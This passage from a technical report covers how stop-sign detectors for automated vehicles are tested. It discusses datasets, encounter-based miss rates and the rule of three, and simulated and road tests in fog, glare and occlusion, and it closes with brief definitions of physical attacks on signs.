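| German benchmark | Germany | 51,840 | 43 | Cropped signs from daytime video |
| LISA | United States | 6,610, with 7,855 signs | 47 | Video frames, some in greyscale |
| COCO | No single country | Over 200,000 | 80, one of them the stop sign | Everyday photographs |
| Mapillary | Worldwide | 100,000, of which 52,453 fully labelled | 313 | Street-level photographs |

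These totals cover all classes of sign, not only stop signs. LISA averages 167 labelled signs per class. The German benchmark averages about 1,200 images per class, but it has 30 images of each physical sign, so each class shows only about 40 different signs on average.

How people collected the images also limits what a test can measure. For Linköping University's Swedish dataset, an operator recorded only while a sign was in view. That saves storage, but it leaves out the long stretches of road without signs, where a detector has most of its chances to report a false one. Mapillary gave priority to images in which existing software had found a sign, so signs that the software tended to miss are probably underrepresented.

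The German benchmark became famous in 2011, when the winning networks beat the average human volunteer. The organisers also chose the best of eight candidates to classify all 12,630 test images. That person scored 99.22%, compared with the networks' 99.46%. On signs with unique shapes, a group that includes the stop sign, the humans made no mistakes, while the winning networks scored 99.22%. The overexposed right-of-way sign mentioned earlier belongs to that group and may explain much of the gap.

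This was a real achievement for the time, but it did not settle whether a car could be trusted to read signs, partly because the images were cropped. The test set also contains only about 420 physical signs, or roughly ten per class, far too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand signs. The organisers had discarded every sign that appeared in fewer than 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds at 25 frames a second, so the benchmark would have excluded a stop sign that came into view late from behind a parked truck. The scoring also treated all mistakes alike, so reading a stop sign as a yield sign counted no more than confusing two speed limits.

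### Signs from other countries

Much of the early research used European signs. In *Detection of US Traffic Signs*, Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015) warned that a system that works well in Europe might not work in the United States. They also nearly doubled the size of the LISA dataset of US signs by adding high-definition video.

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, tested this by removing all images from one region from the training data and then testing on that region's signs. When American images were left out, a standard network called ResNet50 correctly classified 90.7% of the signs in an American dataset. CLIP, a larger model first trained on images paired with text, reached 95.5%. The test images were cropped and showed many kinds of sign, so the figures do not measure how often either model would miss a stop sign.

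A network trained to recognize stop signs in one country will probably work better in others than one trained on most other signs, because so many countries use a red octagon. The word on it varies, with ALTO in Mexico, PARE in Brazil and ARRÊT in Quebec. Japan uses a red triangle pointing downwards, which a network trained only on octagons has not learned to associate with stopping. Mapillary puts signs that mean the same but look different into separate classes, so a developer who uses its classes has to make sure that the vehicle brakes in the same way for every version of the stop sign.

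Zhao and colleagues' dataset combines many earlier ones and has 1.27 million images, about 290,000 of which are altered copies of others. They keep each image and its copies in the same set, but this alone does not keep the 30 frames of each German sign together. Frames of the same sign could therefore be in both the training and test sets, which may make the scores from the ordinary split too high. The scores from tests with a region removed from the training data are easier to trust.

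### Synthetic images

Altering real pictures is the simplest way to get more of them. Zhao and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled signs, changed the brightness and colour, and added blur and noise. They restricted these changes to preserve each sign's meaning, since mirroring an arrow, for example, reverses its direction. Such copies help a network recognise tilted or blurred signs, but 30 altered copies of one sign provide less variety than pictures of 30 different signs.

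Developers can also generate images of signs they have never photographed. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) used generated images for some German sign classes missing from its data. But a generated scene contains only what its makers thought to include or what their software learned from real recordings. For example, a developer who has never seen a stop sign on an open barrier is unlikely to include one.

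Wayve, whose driving network learns the whole task, uses models that generate driving scenes. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall, describes them as recombining real data, not replacing it. That is the company's own account, but using generated scenes alongside real data seems sensible. Engineers can use a generator to put a known sign into fog or behind a bus as often as they like, but they need real data to learn how often that happens on the road and whether the detector makes the same errors on generated fog as on real fog. A carmaker can check the errors by generating scenes it has also filmed and comparing the detector's misses on the two.

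## Measuring error rates and deciding how much testing is enough

The requirement worked out earlier allows one missed sign in 3.3 million encounters. However, developers usually score detectors on single images, and a detector that scores well on those can still miss signs in too many encounters.

### From frames to encounters

The two basic scores are the detection rate, already introduced, and precision, the share of detections that are real. A detection normally counts as correct only if the area its box shares with the human-drawn box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover.

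Both scores change with the threshold. To get a single figure, a program lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against detection rate and measures the area under the curve, which is called the average precision. Mean average precision, the main score in much detection research, averages this figure over all classes. The COCO dataset has 80 classes, so if average precision fell from 0.70 to 0.30 for stop signs alone, the mean would drop by only 0.005.

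An average over conditions has the same weakness, as the earlier example of covered signs showed. A detector that finds 99% of 900 signs in daylight but only 60% of 100 signs at night still has an overall detection rate of 95.1%.

Counting frames also gives too much weight to easy approaches. A car approaching a junction at 5 mph records six times as many frames over the last 50 m as one approaching at 30 mph, although the slower car has far more time to stop.

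Detection should be measured by the share of encounters in which the system confirms the sign before the stopping distance and keeps it confirmed. At 35 mph, the example requirement sets that distance at 65 m, and a camera recording 25 frames a second takes about 160 frames over the last 100 m. A detector that first detects the sign at 66 m and continues to detect it passes, even though it misses the sign in 34% of those frames. Another that detects the sign from 95 m but loses it between 60 m and 45 m fails, despite detecting it in 80% of the frames.

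To measure this, testers need a list of the signs the car passed and the car's distance from each one in every frame. The list has to come from a survey, a checked map or people watching the video. If testers build it from the detector's own output, it will omit every sign the detector missed throughout the approach, and the detector will appear to have missed none.

### Why frame errors cannot be multiplied

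Suppose a detector finds a sign in 95% of frames and the vehicle captures 20 frames as it approaches. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of missing the sign in all 20 would be 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, which is so small that such a miss would never happen in any fleet.

Now suppose instead that leaves completely hide 1% of signs throughout the approach, and that the detector finds the others in 96% of frames. The average per frame is still 95%, but at least 1% of encounters fail. The two calculations start from the same score and differ by a factor of 10²⁴. The first is wrong because whatever hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. (The driving simulator described earlier, which dropped detections at random, made the same assumption.)

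When engineers combine several detectors, the estimated error rate depends on whether the detectors fail independently. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) designed an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains with three modules. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and the train brakes if any of the six channels reports an obstacle. They assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, all six channels fail together about four times in a billion. With two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, the system would fail dangerously 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour, far below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷.

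They planned to test the channels' independence, rather than assume it, by finding which pixels each channel relied on and checking statistically whether the two sets of pixels were related. But two channels can rely on different parts of an obstacle and still both miss it when it is the colour of the track bed. At two obstacles a day, the system exceeds the tolerable rate if even one obstacle in about 830,000 is missed by all six channels.

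Gleirscher and colleagues identify one shared cause of failure, bad weather, and expect at least one channel to detect the degraded image and stop the train. That may work for fog, which degrades the whole image, but a branch in front of a stop sign leaves the rest of the image sharp, so there is no image fault to detect. They also note that under EN 50129, the railway standard they follow, redundancy counts as protection only against random hardware faults, which excludes the errors of a badly trained network.

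### How many clean encounters are enough

Counting whole encounters avoids the multiplication. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n encounters without a miss, a tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million encounters without a miss, and showing that it meets the example requirement of one in 3.3 million takes about ten million.

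A single miss raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test must grow from 10 million encounters to nearly 16 million. Even a detector with half the allowed miss rate has only about a 22% chance of completing 10 million encounters without a miss. For a chance of about 75%, its miss rate must be about a tenth of the allowed rate.

The rule applies separately to each condition. A thousand nighttime encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate at night is probably below 0.3%, even if the fleet has had millions of daytime encounters without a miss.

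The hypothetical fleet of 6,000 cars in the error budget passes a million stop signs a day, so it would reach ten million encounters in ten days. But those cars pass the same signs repeatedly, and a sign that is easy to see one day is usually easy to see the next. If the ten million encounters involve only 10,000 different signs, they are good evidence about those signs. For a street the fleet has never visited, the number of independent trials is closer to 10,000, and the limit on the miss rate is about one in 3,300.

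Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, argue that such limits on a network's error rate connect machine learning to ordinary safety engineering. Engineers already set a tolerable rate for each hazard, and they can include the limit in that calculation as they would the failure rate of any other part. The calculation must also account for the limit's confidence level and the fact that it holds only for conditions like those in the test.

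### What a software update does to the evidence

Retraining changes the model's weights in ways nobody can interpret, so strictly speaking, the count of error-free stop-sign encounters returns to zero with every update. If the fleet needs ten days to rebuild that count, customers spend those ten days using software that has not yet met the requirement.

A carmaker can recover much of the evidence before release by running the new detector on stored recordings of old encounters. Suppose the old version's miss rate is known to be below 0.3 per million encounters, and the new version finds every sign the old one found in a million recorded encounters. By the rule of three, new misses occur in fewer than 3 encounters per million. Adding the two limits gives 3.3 per million for the new version, eleven times the old limit. The old version's record helps very little unless there are about as many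 recorded encounters as there were in the original test.

The new network must also not have been trained on the recordings, for the reasons given under leakage. If the update changes the camera or its mounting position, the stored images no longer match what the car's camera will record.

### The mileage argument and the replies to it

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same statistics to whole cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below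 a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

Fleets have grown since, which weakens part of the argument. A million customers' cars, each driven the American average of 29 miles a day, cover 275 million miles in under ten days. But with driver assistance, a person corrects the system's mistakes during those miles, so they do not show how the car would drive on its own.

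A company can also count missed stop signs, which are more common than deaths. Test vehicles would encounter ten million stop signs in about 1.7 million miles on streets where signs are as frequent as on the university campus mentioned earlier, or in 100 million miles on roads with a sign every ten miles. However, this method also requires an estimate of how often a missed sign leads to a crash, which was the least certain number in the error budget.

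Scenario tests require less driving because testers choose the situations. If leaves mostly cover one sign in 1,000, a car driving at random needs about a million encounters to meet 1,000 covered signs, while a test team can seek them out. The overall miss rate is the sum of the miss rates in each scenario, each multiplied by that scenario's share of real encounters. If the system misses 2% of the covered signs and no others, the overall rate is one in 50,000, about 66 times the permitted rate. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the list of scenarios and their shares, and it leaves out misses in any situation that nobody thought to list.

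*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) extends this to drives in which one scenario follows another. It derives an upper limit on the chance of failure when a car repeats one scenario any number of times, and another for sequences that the designer can't predict. In a case study with F1Tenth, a small-scale racing car, the second limit covers any arrangement of the track, which is useful because nobody knows in what order a car will meet its junctions. But the limits can be well above the true risk, and the calculations use simplified models of the car, so the paper advises treating the probabilities with caution.

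Simulation lets engineers test many encounters at little cost, and Borg and colleagues recommend simulated tests of the whole system for cars with learned components. But it is hard to know how well the detector's results on simulated images carry over to the road. Engineers can measure the difference by filming real approaches, rebuilding each one in the simulator and comparing the distances at which the detector confirms the sign. If it typically confirms a sign at 75 m in the simulator but at 60 m on the road, it can meet the 65 m requirement in simulation and still fail it on the road.

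Even if a simulator matches the real result on all 300 rebuilt approaches, it could still be wrong about as many as one approach in 100, by the rule of three. A million simulated encounters without a miss therefore cannot support a claim of three misses per million on the road. Simulation is much better for finding failures, because engineers can check on a test track whether each one is real.

Some of the evidence must come from public roads, and staged release limits the harm while it accumulates. Suppose a company has recorded n stop-sign encounters without a miss and lets its fleet drive through ten times as many before the next review. The miss rate is probably below 3/n, so the fleet should miss at most 30 signs in that stage. Under the error budget, each miss has a 0.9% chance of hurting someone, so 30 misses would cause about 0.27 injury crashes on average. This estimate is the same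 at every stage, because the upper limit on the miss rate falls as fast as the number of encounters rises. It no longer holds if the next stage takes the cars to faster roads or to a city with different signs, and it depends on the company stopping when misses appear.

### Peleska and colleagues' test

All these counts are made without examining how the detector works internally. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) do examine this in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their application is again the freight train, and they want to limit the network's failures to report an obstacle that is in the image.

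Peleska and colleagues begin with the simple method of showing the network randomly chosen images and counting its mistakes. If it misses about 4% of obstacles, and the tester wants 99.9% confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points higher, the test needs about 368,000 images. They see the method's crucial weakness as its assumption that the images are independent. A person may pick a cow, a car and a fallen tree as three different tests, but the network may process all three in much the same way, leaving other parts of it untested.

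Their alternative uses the network's own calculations to sort the images. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if a tester can change one gradually into the other without the network's answer changing along the way. Some classes contain only missed obstacles, and others only false alarms. The test then has four steps:

1. Sort the training and validation images into classes.
2. Draw new images at random, in batches large enough for each batch to hit every known class at least once.
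3. Work out the miss rate in each batch, and use the variation between batches to set an upper limit on the true rate.
4. Estimate how common an undiscovered class could be without having turned up.

The batch size comes from the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards when each packet holds one random card. The number depends mostly on the rarest cards. The worked example has ten types of obstacle, which appear alone or in pairs, making 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, so the test must cover 330 classes of mistakes. A randomly drawn image has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of falling into any particular class.

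Covering them all would take 52,617 images on average, and batches of 90,000 were always enough in the simulations. Five batches contain 450,000 images. With an assumed miss rate of 2%, the upper limit is just under 2.1% at 99.9% confidence.

To estimate how rare an undiscovered class must be, Peleska and colleagues simulated the test with an extra class added. Every batch contained the class when it made up one image in 10,000, and no batch lacked it until it was as rare as one in 100,000. They conclude that any class still undiscovered must be at least that rare. The rule of three gives a similar answer. If 450,000 independent images turn up nothing new, all the undiscovered classes together probably account for less than one image in 150,000.

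The new test therefore uses more images than the simple one, but it gives a reason to believe that they exercised the whole network. That reason holds only if the images are a random sample of what the train will meet, since a class that is common in the collection may be rare on the track. It also depends on smooth approximations, which replace parts of the network so that the method can trace the classes. The numbers in the example are invented because no public set of real railway obstacles existed, so the example shows the size of the test but not how a real network performs.

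A limit of 2% is enough for the train only because the design multiplies the error rates of several channels, which raises the problem of shared failures described above. That limit is far higher than one stop sign in 3.3 million. Peleska and colleagues think that current training methods cannot guarantee an error rate below 1% per image. They reject as unjustified an earlier target of one in a trillion, which would have needed about ten trillion images. For a stop sign, the same approach could show that a test set covers the network well, but the miss rate per encounter would still have to be measured by counting encounters.

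### What a confidence score is worth

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of detections scoring near 0.9 are real signs. To check this, testers group the detections on held-back images by score and calculate the share of real signs in each group. If only 80% of detections scoring near 0.9 are real, the detector is overconfident. Engineers can often correct this by rescaling the scores, without retraining the network.

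Averaging can also hide poor calibration. For example, a detector might score 1,000 detections near 0.9, with 900 from daylight, of which 95% are real, and 100 from night, of which 45% are real. Overall, exactly 90% are real, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated even though its scores are far too high at night. Calibration also doesn't account for signs that received no box at all, which are the dangerous errors.

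*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) attaches a statistical guarantee to a classifier's confidence scores and uses it to limit the chance that a run ends badly. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the limit holds with a stated confidence. The method measures only how often the classifier fails to flag the first unsafe moment in a run. Suppose that 2% of runs would become unsafe without intervention, that the classifier fails to flag 1% of those first unsafe moments, and that a flag always triggers a safe response. Then at most 0.02% of runs end badly.

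Each run contributes one moment, so the calculation does not multiply error rates from neighbouring frames. The same approach would suit stop signs. The natural moment to test is the last frame before the vehicle reaches its stopping distance from the sign, when a missing detection starts to matter.

### Testing a network with no sign output

When a driving network outputs only a path, testers can still count the encounters in which the car stopped before the line, and they can apply the rule of three to that count too. But the count includes stops the car made because of a van or the look of the street rather than the sign.

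Running each approach twice, once with the stop sign and once without, shows how much the car relies on the sign rather than the surroundings. Engineers can cover the sign on a test track or paint it out of a recording. Suppose the car stops in 990 of 1,000 approaches with the sign and in 600 without it. The sign then accounts for only about 390 of the 990 stops, and the surroundings account for the rest. Engineers can also put a stop sign on a straight road far from any junction to test whether the network responds to the sign without other cues to stop. If they edit recordings, they should also paint out an irrelevant object, such as a litter bin, to check that the editing itself does not change the planned path.

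Recorded drives are only useful for the first moments of a test, because they show what the camera saw while the original driver braked. If the network would have braked later, the car would be closer to the sign and moving faster than in the recording, and the recording has no images from that position. Testing a complete stop therefore requires a simulator or a real road.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) takes another approach. It trains a classifier that uses the output of one of the network's inner layers to detect whether the input has a certain property, which could be a stop sign ahead. Engineers then try to prove that the network's output is safe for every input the classifier marks as having that property.

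The proof leaves out any image in which the checker overlooks the sign. The paper calls the probability of such an image γ, and its guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. That can mislead because γ is a share of all images, most of which contain no stop sign. If signs appear in 1% of images and the checker overlooks every one, γ is 1% and the 99% guarantee covers no stop signs. A tester would need to know how often the checker overlooks the sign in images that contain one and then, as with any detector, in what share of encounters with signs it does so.

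## Testing in bad weather, poor light and with hidden or lookalike signs

Fog, glare and signs behind parked vans are rare in ordinary driving, so testers create these conditions in a simulator or on a real road. They then measure how close the car gets before its software recognises the sign.

### NIST's simulated approaches

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST tested stop-sign detection in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulated car approached a stop sign on a straight road at a constant 30 mph. Five detectors, all trained on COCO, processed its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR.

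The first set of runs varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and compass direction, each at three levels. It combined these with four arrangements of the sign, giving 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4): in full view, slightly hidden by an ambulance, moderately hidden by an ambulance, and in front of a fire engine that camouflaged it. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added trees, bushes, poles, a pedestrian, graffiti and altered signs.

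The five detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, which is its stopping distance on a dry road, and did not fall below 0.75 after that. In clear weather with nothing blocking the sign, the average reached 0.75 well before that point and kept rising.

A parked ambulance that partly hid the sign caused a failure even in clear weather. The detector's average confidence was near zero at 25.55 m from the sign and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m. A car that began to react at that distance would stop about 12 m past the sign.

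With the same ambulance on a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m and reached 0.75 at about 12.55 m. At a threshold of 0.60, the car would have detected the sign, lost it within three metres and then detected it again.

In another run, under a clear sky, the researchers changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. Confidence started at about 0.65, dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 m, and had recovered only to 0.40 at the stopping distance. It then climbed to 0.70, fell to 0.42 at 16.55 m, and became steadily high only at about 8 m. The five detectors agreed closely with one another at the 0.15 low point, so agreement between detectors does not show that they are right.

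The paper describes eight failures in detail:

| Sign | Weather and light | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Finally high at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly behind ambulance | Clear, day | Near 0 | 13.5 m |
| Partly behind ambulance | Rain, night | Near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Partly behind ambulance | Rain and some cloud, day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly behind ambulance | Cloud, some rain and fog, night | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
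| Partly behind tree | Full cloud, heaviest rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered | Clear, day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered | Clear, sun 10° below the horizon | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered | Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that, of the weather settings, fog and low light impaired recognition most. In the four ambulance cases, however, bad weather delayed recognition by only one or two metres, while the ambulance alone delayed it by at least 12. The run with the tree had far worse weather than the first ambulance run, yet it came close to passing at the stopping distance. How much of the sign was visible to the camera seems to have mattered more than the weather, although eight selected runs are not enough to confirm this.

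### The road tests

The researchers also drove a real test vehicle towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. They used only the camera, although the vehicle also carried lidar and radar. A human stayed in control.

At 10 mph, average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 m from the sign and stayed high until 12 m. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered at about 7 m. The stopping distance at that speed is about 6 m, so the car could still have stopped, but software that relied on only the latest frame might have released the brakes during the dip.

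At 25 mph, confidence stayed at about zero until the car was within its stopping distance of just under 20 m, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. A car reacting at about 13 m would stop about 7 m past the sign. All five detectors again gave the same result, but this time they failed to detect the sign.

The paper describes only one approach at each speed, so the result could be due to the higher speed, which blurs the image, or to a small difference in where the person stood.

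### What the NIST study cannot show

Vassilev and colleagues report that "a significant portion" of scenarios went well but do not give a pass rate, so the eight cases show how detection can fail but not how often. The test grid includes dense fog as often as clear air, so any pass rate would need to be weighted by how often each condition occurs on the road.

None of the five detectors comes from a production car. A carmaker would train its network on images from its own cameras, including images taken in wet or dark conditions.

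The test also leaves out the tracker and the map. A car with sign memory would probably have continued to act on the sign during the brief dip at 10 mph. Sign memory would not have helped with the ambulance, because the car had not detected the sign earlier, but a map showing the sign might have.

The average confidence of the five detectors is not a calibrated probability. An average of 0.40 can mean that two detectors scored 1 and three scored 0, or that all five scored close to 0.40. Different detectors can also give different scores to equally reliable detections, so an average of 0.75 does not correspond to a fixed error rate.

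The rain results may be too favourable because the pass mark is still the stopping distance on a dry road. A detector could pass by detecting the sign from 26 m away in simulated rain, although the car might need about 51 m to stop on wet asphalt.

CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera has no motion blur at speed. Testing every combination also quickly becomes impractical, since adding one more setting with three levels would increase the number of scenarios from 972 to 2,916. Vassilev and colleagues suggest sampling scenarios at random or concentrating the search around those with poor results.

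### Weather and darkness in recorded driving

Real recordings can contradict simulator results on the effect of darkness. Lazar and colleagues at Qualcomm compared the output of their full system, which combines camera, lidar and a tracker, with labels that people had checked. Across more than 2,500 hours of recordings, the system missed 0.49% of signs overall, 0.67% by day and 0.17% at night.

One likely reason is that headlights make a sign's reflective coating stand out against a dark background. Cars also tend to drive more slowly at night, so the camera gets more images of each sign. However, people find distant signs hard to spot in dark recordings, and a sign that neither the system nor the annotator found doesn't count as a miss. Lazar and colleagues therefore treat the night figure as a lower bound.

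Weather made less difference than the type of road. The system missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, 0.72% in fog, 0.44% in heavy rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. By road type, it missed 0.32% in cities and 1.16% on highways. The snow figure, like the night figure, may be too low because annotators overlooked some signs, which is easy to do when snow covers them. Only 1,629 of the 221,068 recordings were made in fog, or roughly 18 hours if they are equally long.

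These figures are again the company's own, cover all kinds of signs, and don't separate the camera's contribution from the lidar's. They are better evidence than the NIST runs of how a system built for cars performs, but even at night the system missed about one sign in 600. The example requirement for stop signs allowed one miss in 3.3 million encounters.

For the "low-clarity" test in another recent benchmark, Zhao and colleagues selected images of signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, so it mainly measures the effect of distance rather than weather.

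### Glare and a dirty lens

Direct sunlight can saturate a camera sensor, leaving a bright patch with no detail. The NIST paper describes one of its altered-sign runs as severe sun glare, but the sun in that run was 10° below the horizon, the angle the paper uses elsewhere for night. The run therefore doesn't test a camera facing a low sun.

GLARE, a public dataset released in 2023, is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found that the glare is mostly in the sky, not on the signs. GLARE labels only one sign per image, even where several are visible, and the labeled sign can change from one frame to the next. A detector that correctly finds the other signs would therefore appear to make false detections.

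Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, found that the flashing lights of an emergency vehicle make a detector's confidence fluctuate and drop below the detection threshold. They tested four existing methods for removing flare from images and found them too slow and not effective enough for live driving. The study concerns the detection of vehicles, but school buses in the United States show their stop signs beside flashing red lights, so testers should include that case.

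Dirt on the lens can also hide a sign. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists mud, insects and condensation among the causes of blind spots and blur. Even a small smear can hide a distant sign for much of the car's approach, because the sign is small and moves slowly across the image. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image taken through a 60° lens, a smear 100 pixels wide in the wrong place can completely hide a sign 4 m to the side from 100 m until about 46 m. By then the car is too close for a gentle stop from 30 mph. The smear can hide other signs in the same way until someone cleans the lens.

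*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that few real images of dirty lenses are available. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) therefore adds artificial scratches, rain, dirt and soiling to recorded street scenes, so testers can compare the same scene with a clean and a dirty lens. As with generated fog, they still need some real images to check the results against.

*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) argues for protecting the lens itself, because software can sharpen a slightly blurred picture but cannot recover a sign hidden by mud on the lens. It also reviews water-repellent coatings and lenses that vibrate to shake off drops. Tests should include the cleaning system, because a blocked lens is a much smaller problem if the car clears it in two seconds than if the owner has to wipe it.

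### Faded, damaged and partly hidden signs

Research on altered signs often uses graffiti and stickers, but road authorities deal with many other kinds of damage. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) presents 970 pairs of images from National Highways, a British road authority, each showing a sign undamaged and again at a later inspection. The most common defect is a loose or detached sign face, with 184 examples, while only 20 signs are vandalised. The collection may not reflect how common each defect is on the road, but it suggests that tests should include twisted and hanging signs.

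*A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) covers fading as well. The researchers made 300 of its 706 images of damaged signs by altering other images, for example to imitate sun-bleached colours or a bent sign. The framework also assesses how well signs reflect light at night. A sign can look fine in daylight after its coating has stopped reflecting headlights properly, and the Qualcomm system's low miss rate at night probably depends on reflective coatings.

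Both projects are meant to help road authorities find signs that need repair, and neither measures how often a car misses those signs. The British pairs would suit a test of this because they show the same sign before and after the damage. NIST's altered sign is a poor substitute because the researchers changed its colour, contrast and texture together and did not match the change to a measured degree of fading.

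Testers need to know how much of a partly hidden sign was visible. Lazar and colleagues trained a classifier to judge this, partly to separate software errors from signs that no camera could have seen. It flagged 92% of fully or partly hidden signs, but when it had to grade how much was hidden in steps of 25%, it graded only 36% of the three-quarters hidden signs correctly. The human labels for such signs are also subjective. On a test track, engineers can avoid having to estimate by covering a measured part of the sign with a board.

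Distinguishing visible signs that the detector missed from signs that no camera could have seen is useful for improving the detector, but running a stop sign hidden behind an ambulance is just as dangerous as running a visible one.

### Lookalikes and signs meant for someone else

Lookalike signs are harder to study because many different things can resemble a stop sign. Published measurements of how cars respond to pictures of stop signs on billboards or clothing are hard to find.

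The best figures concern real signs that don't apply to the car. Lazar and colleagues first marked a sign as relevant if it stood within 5 m of a lane, but 46% of the signs marked this way were not relevant. Requiring the sign to lie inside an area drawn around the lanes reduced that to 36%. Both rules also rejected 11% of the signs that did apply. That is over 20 times the 0.49% that the full detection system missed, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests.

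The system also identifies signs that form part of a larger panel, such as a speed-limit disc on an information board. It checks that the smaller sign's box lies inside the larger one, that the two signs are almost touching in three dimensions, and that they face the same way. The last two checks stop it from grouping a sign with a separate panel behind it. On road signs, it found 99% of these cases, and 99% of those it reported were correct. A similar check might catch a stop sign pictured on a billboard, but that would need its own test.

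A rule that ignored any stop sign worn or held by a person would keep the car from braking for signs printed on T-shirts, but it would also make the car ignore road workers holding real stop signs. Tests of lookalikes should therefore always include the real signs they resemble, so that engineers do not reduce false stops in a way that makes the car miss real signs.

### Pedestrians at night

Cars are also tested on detecting pedestrians in poor light. *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, a 2023 conference paper by Hsu, reports tests of eleven cars approaching a test pedestrian at 40 km/h on an unlit track. The pedestrian crossed from either side, stood facing away or walked away from the car. Hsu recorded whether and when each car gave a collision warning.

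Night results with high beams were similar to daylight results, but otherwise the results varied significantly. No pattern held for all eleven cars. A car could perform well with one combination of lighting and movement and badly with another, and some took longer to detect a pedestrian who wasn't crossing.

Qualcomm's good results for signs at night are not evidence of how well pedestrians are detected, because ordinary clothes have no reflective coating. Hsu's results also show that "night" is too broad a test condition. In sign tests too, testers should record the headlight setting and the condition of the coating.

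Developers can find such gaps by checking the training data before anyone drives a car. Hsu reviewed eight public pedestrian datasets and found none with snow or fog. Three included people at night, but none of those recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam. A developer who used only these datasets would have little reason to expect reliable detection in snow.

### From test results to limits on driving

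Such findings help define the operational design domain, which limits where and when the system may drive. Hsu uses a classification that covers road types, speed limits, rain, fog, low sun and headlight settings. Vassilev and colleagues propose basing the limits partly on the conditions in which their detectors failed, although a carmaker would have to repeat the tests with its own system.

The stopping-distance calculation can turn a detection distance into a speed limit. Suppose a system reliably confirms stop signs at 40 m in moderate fog. With a one-second reaction time and gentle braking of 2.5 m/s², the car can stop from about 26 mph, so its limit in that fog might be 25 mph. The limit would have to be lower on a very slippery road, because at a friction coefficient of 0.25 the tyres can barely brake that hard.

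The same calculation for the sign behind the ambulance, which was confirmed at 13.55 m, gives a maximum speed of about 14 mph. A company is unlikely to accept that limit on every street. It also cannot simply exclude hidden signs from the domain, because a car has no way to tell that a hidden sign is there unless a map shows it. Companies therefore need other safeguards in addition to limits on speed and weather.

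Testing every part of a domain takes many approaches to a stop sign. Four speed ranges, three levels of rain and three kinds of light make 36 combinations. By the rule of three, 300 approaches without a miss in each combination, or 10,800 in total, would show only that the miss rate in each is probably below 1%. It makes sense to begin with a narrow domain, such as dry daylight at low speed, and add conditions as evidence accumulates.

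The car must also recognise when it can't see well enough. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving did not detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver too late. The conditions under investigation include sun glare, fog and dust. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* notes that Full Self-Driving relies only on cameras. Tesla later updated the software that detects poor visibility, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

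The reported failures involved a pedestrian and vehicles ahead, not stop signs, but the same weakness would undermine a fog limit set from stop-sign tests. Engineers therefore also need to test in fog just beyond the limit and check that the car detects the fog and slows down or warns the driver in time.

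## Deliberate attacks on stop signs, in the laboratory and on production cars

People can deliberately hide stop signs from detectors, as fog, dirt and parked vans do by accident. A hiding attack is a physical change, such as a pattern of stickers, that makes a detector miss a real sign. An appearing attack makes the detector report a sign where there is none. A misclassification attack makes it detect the sign but mistake it for another kind, such as a speed limit sign.

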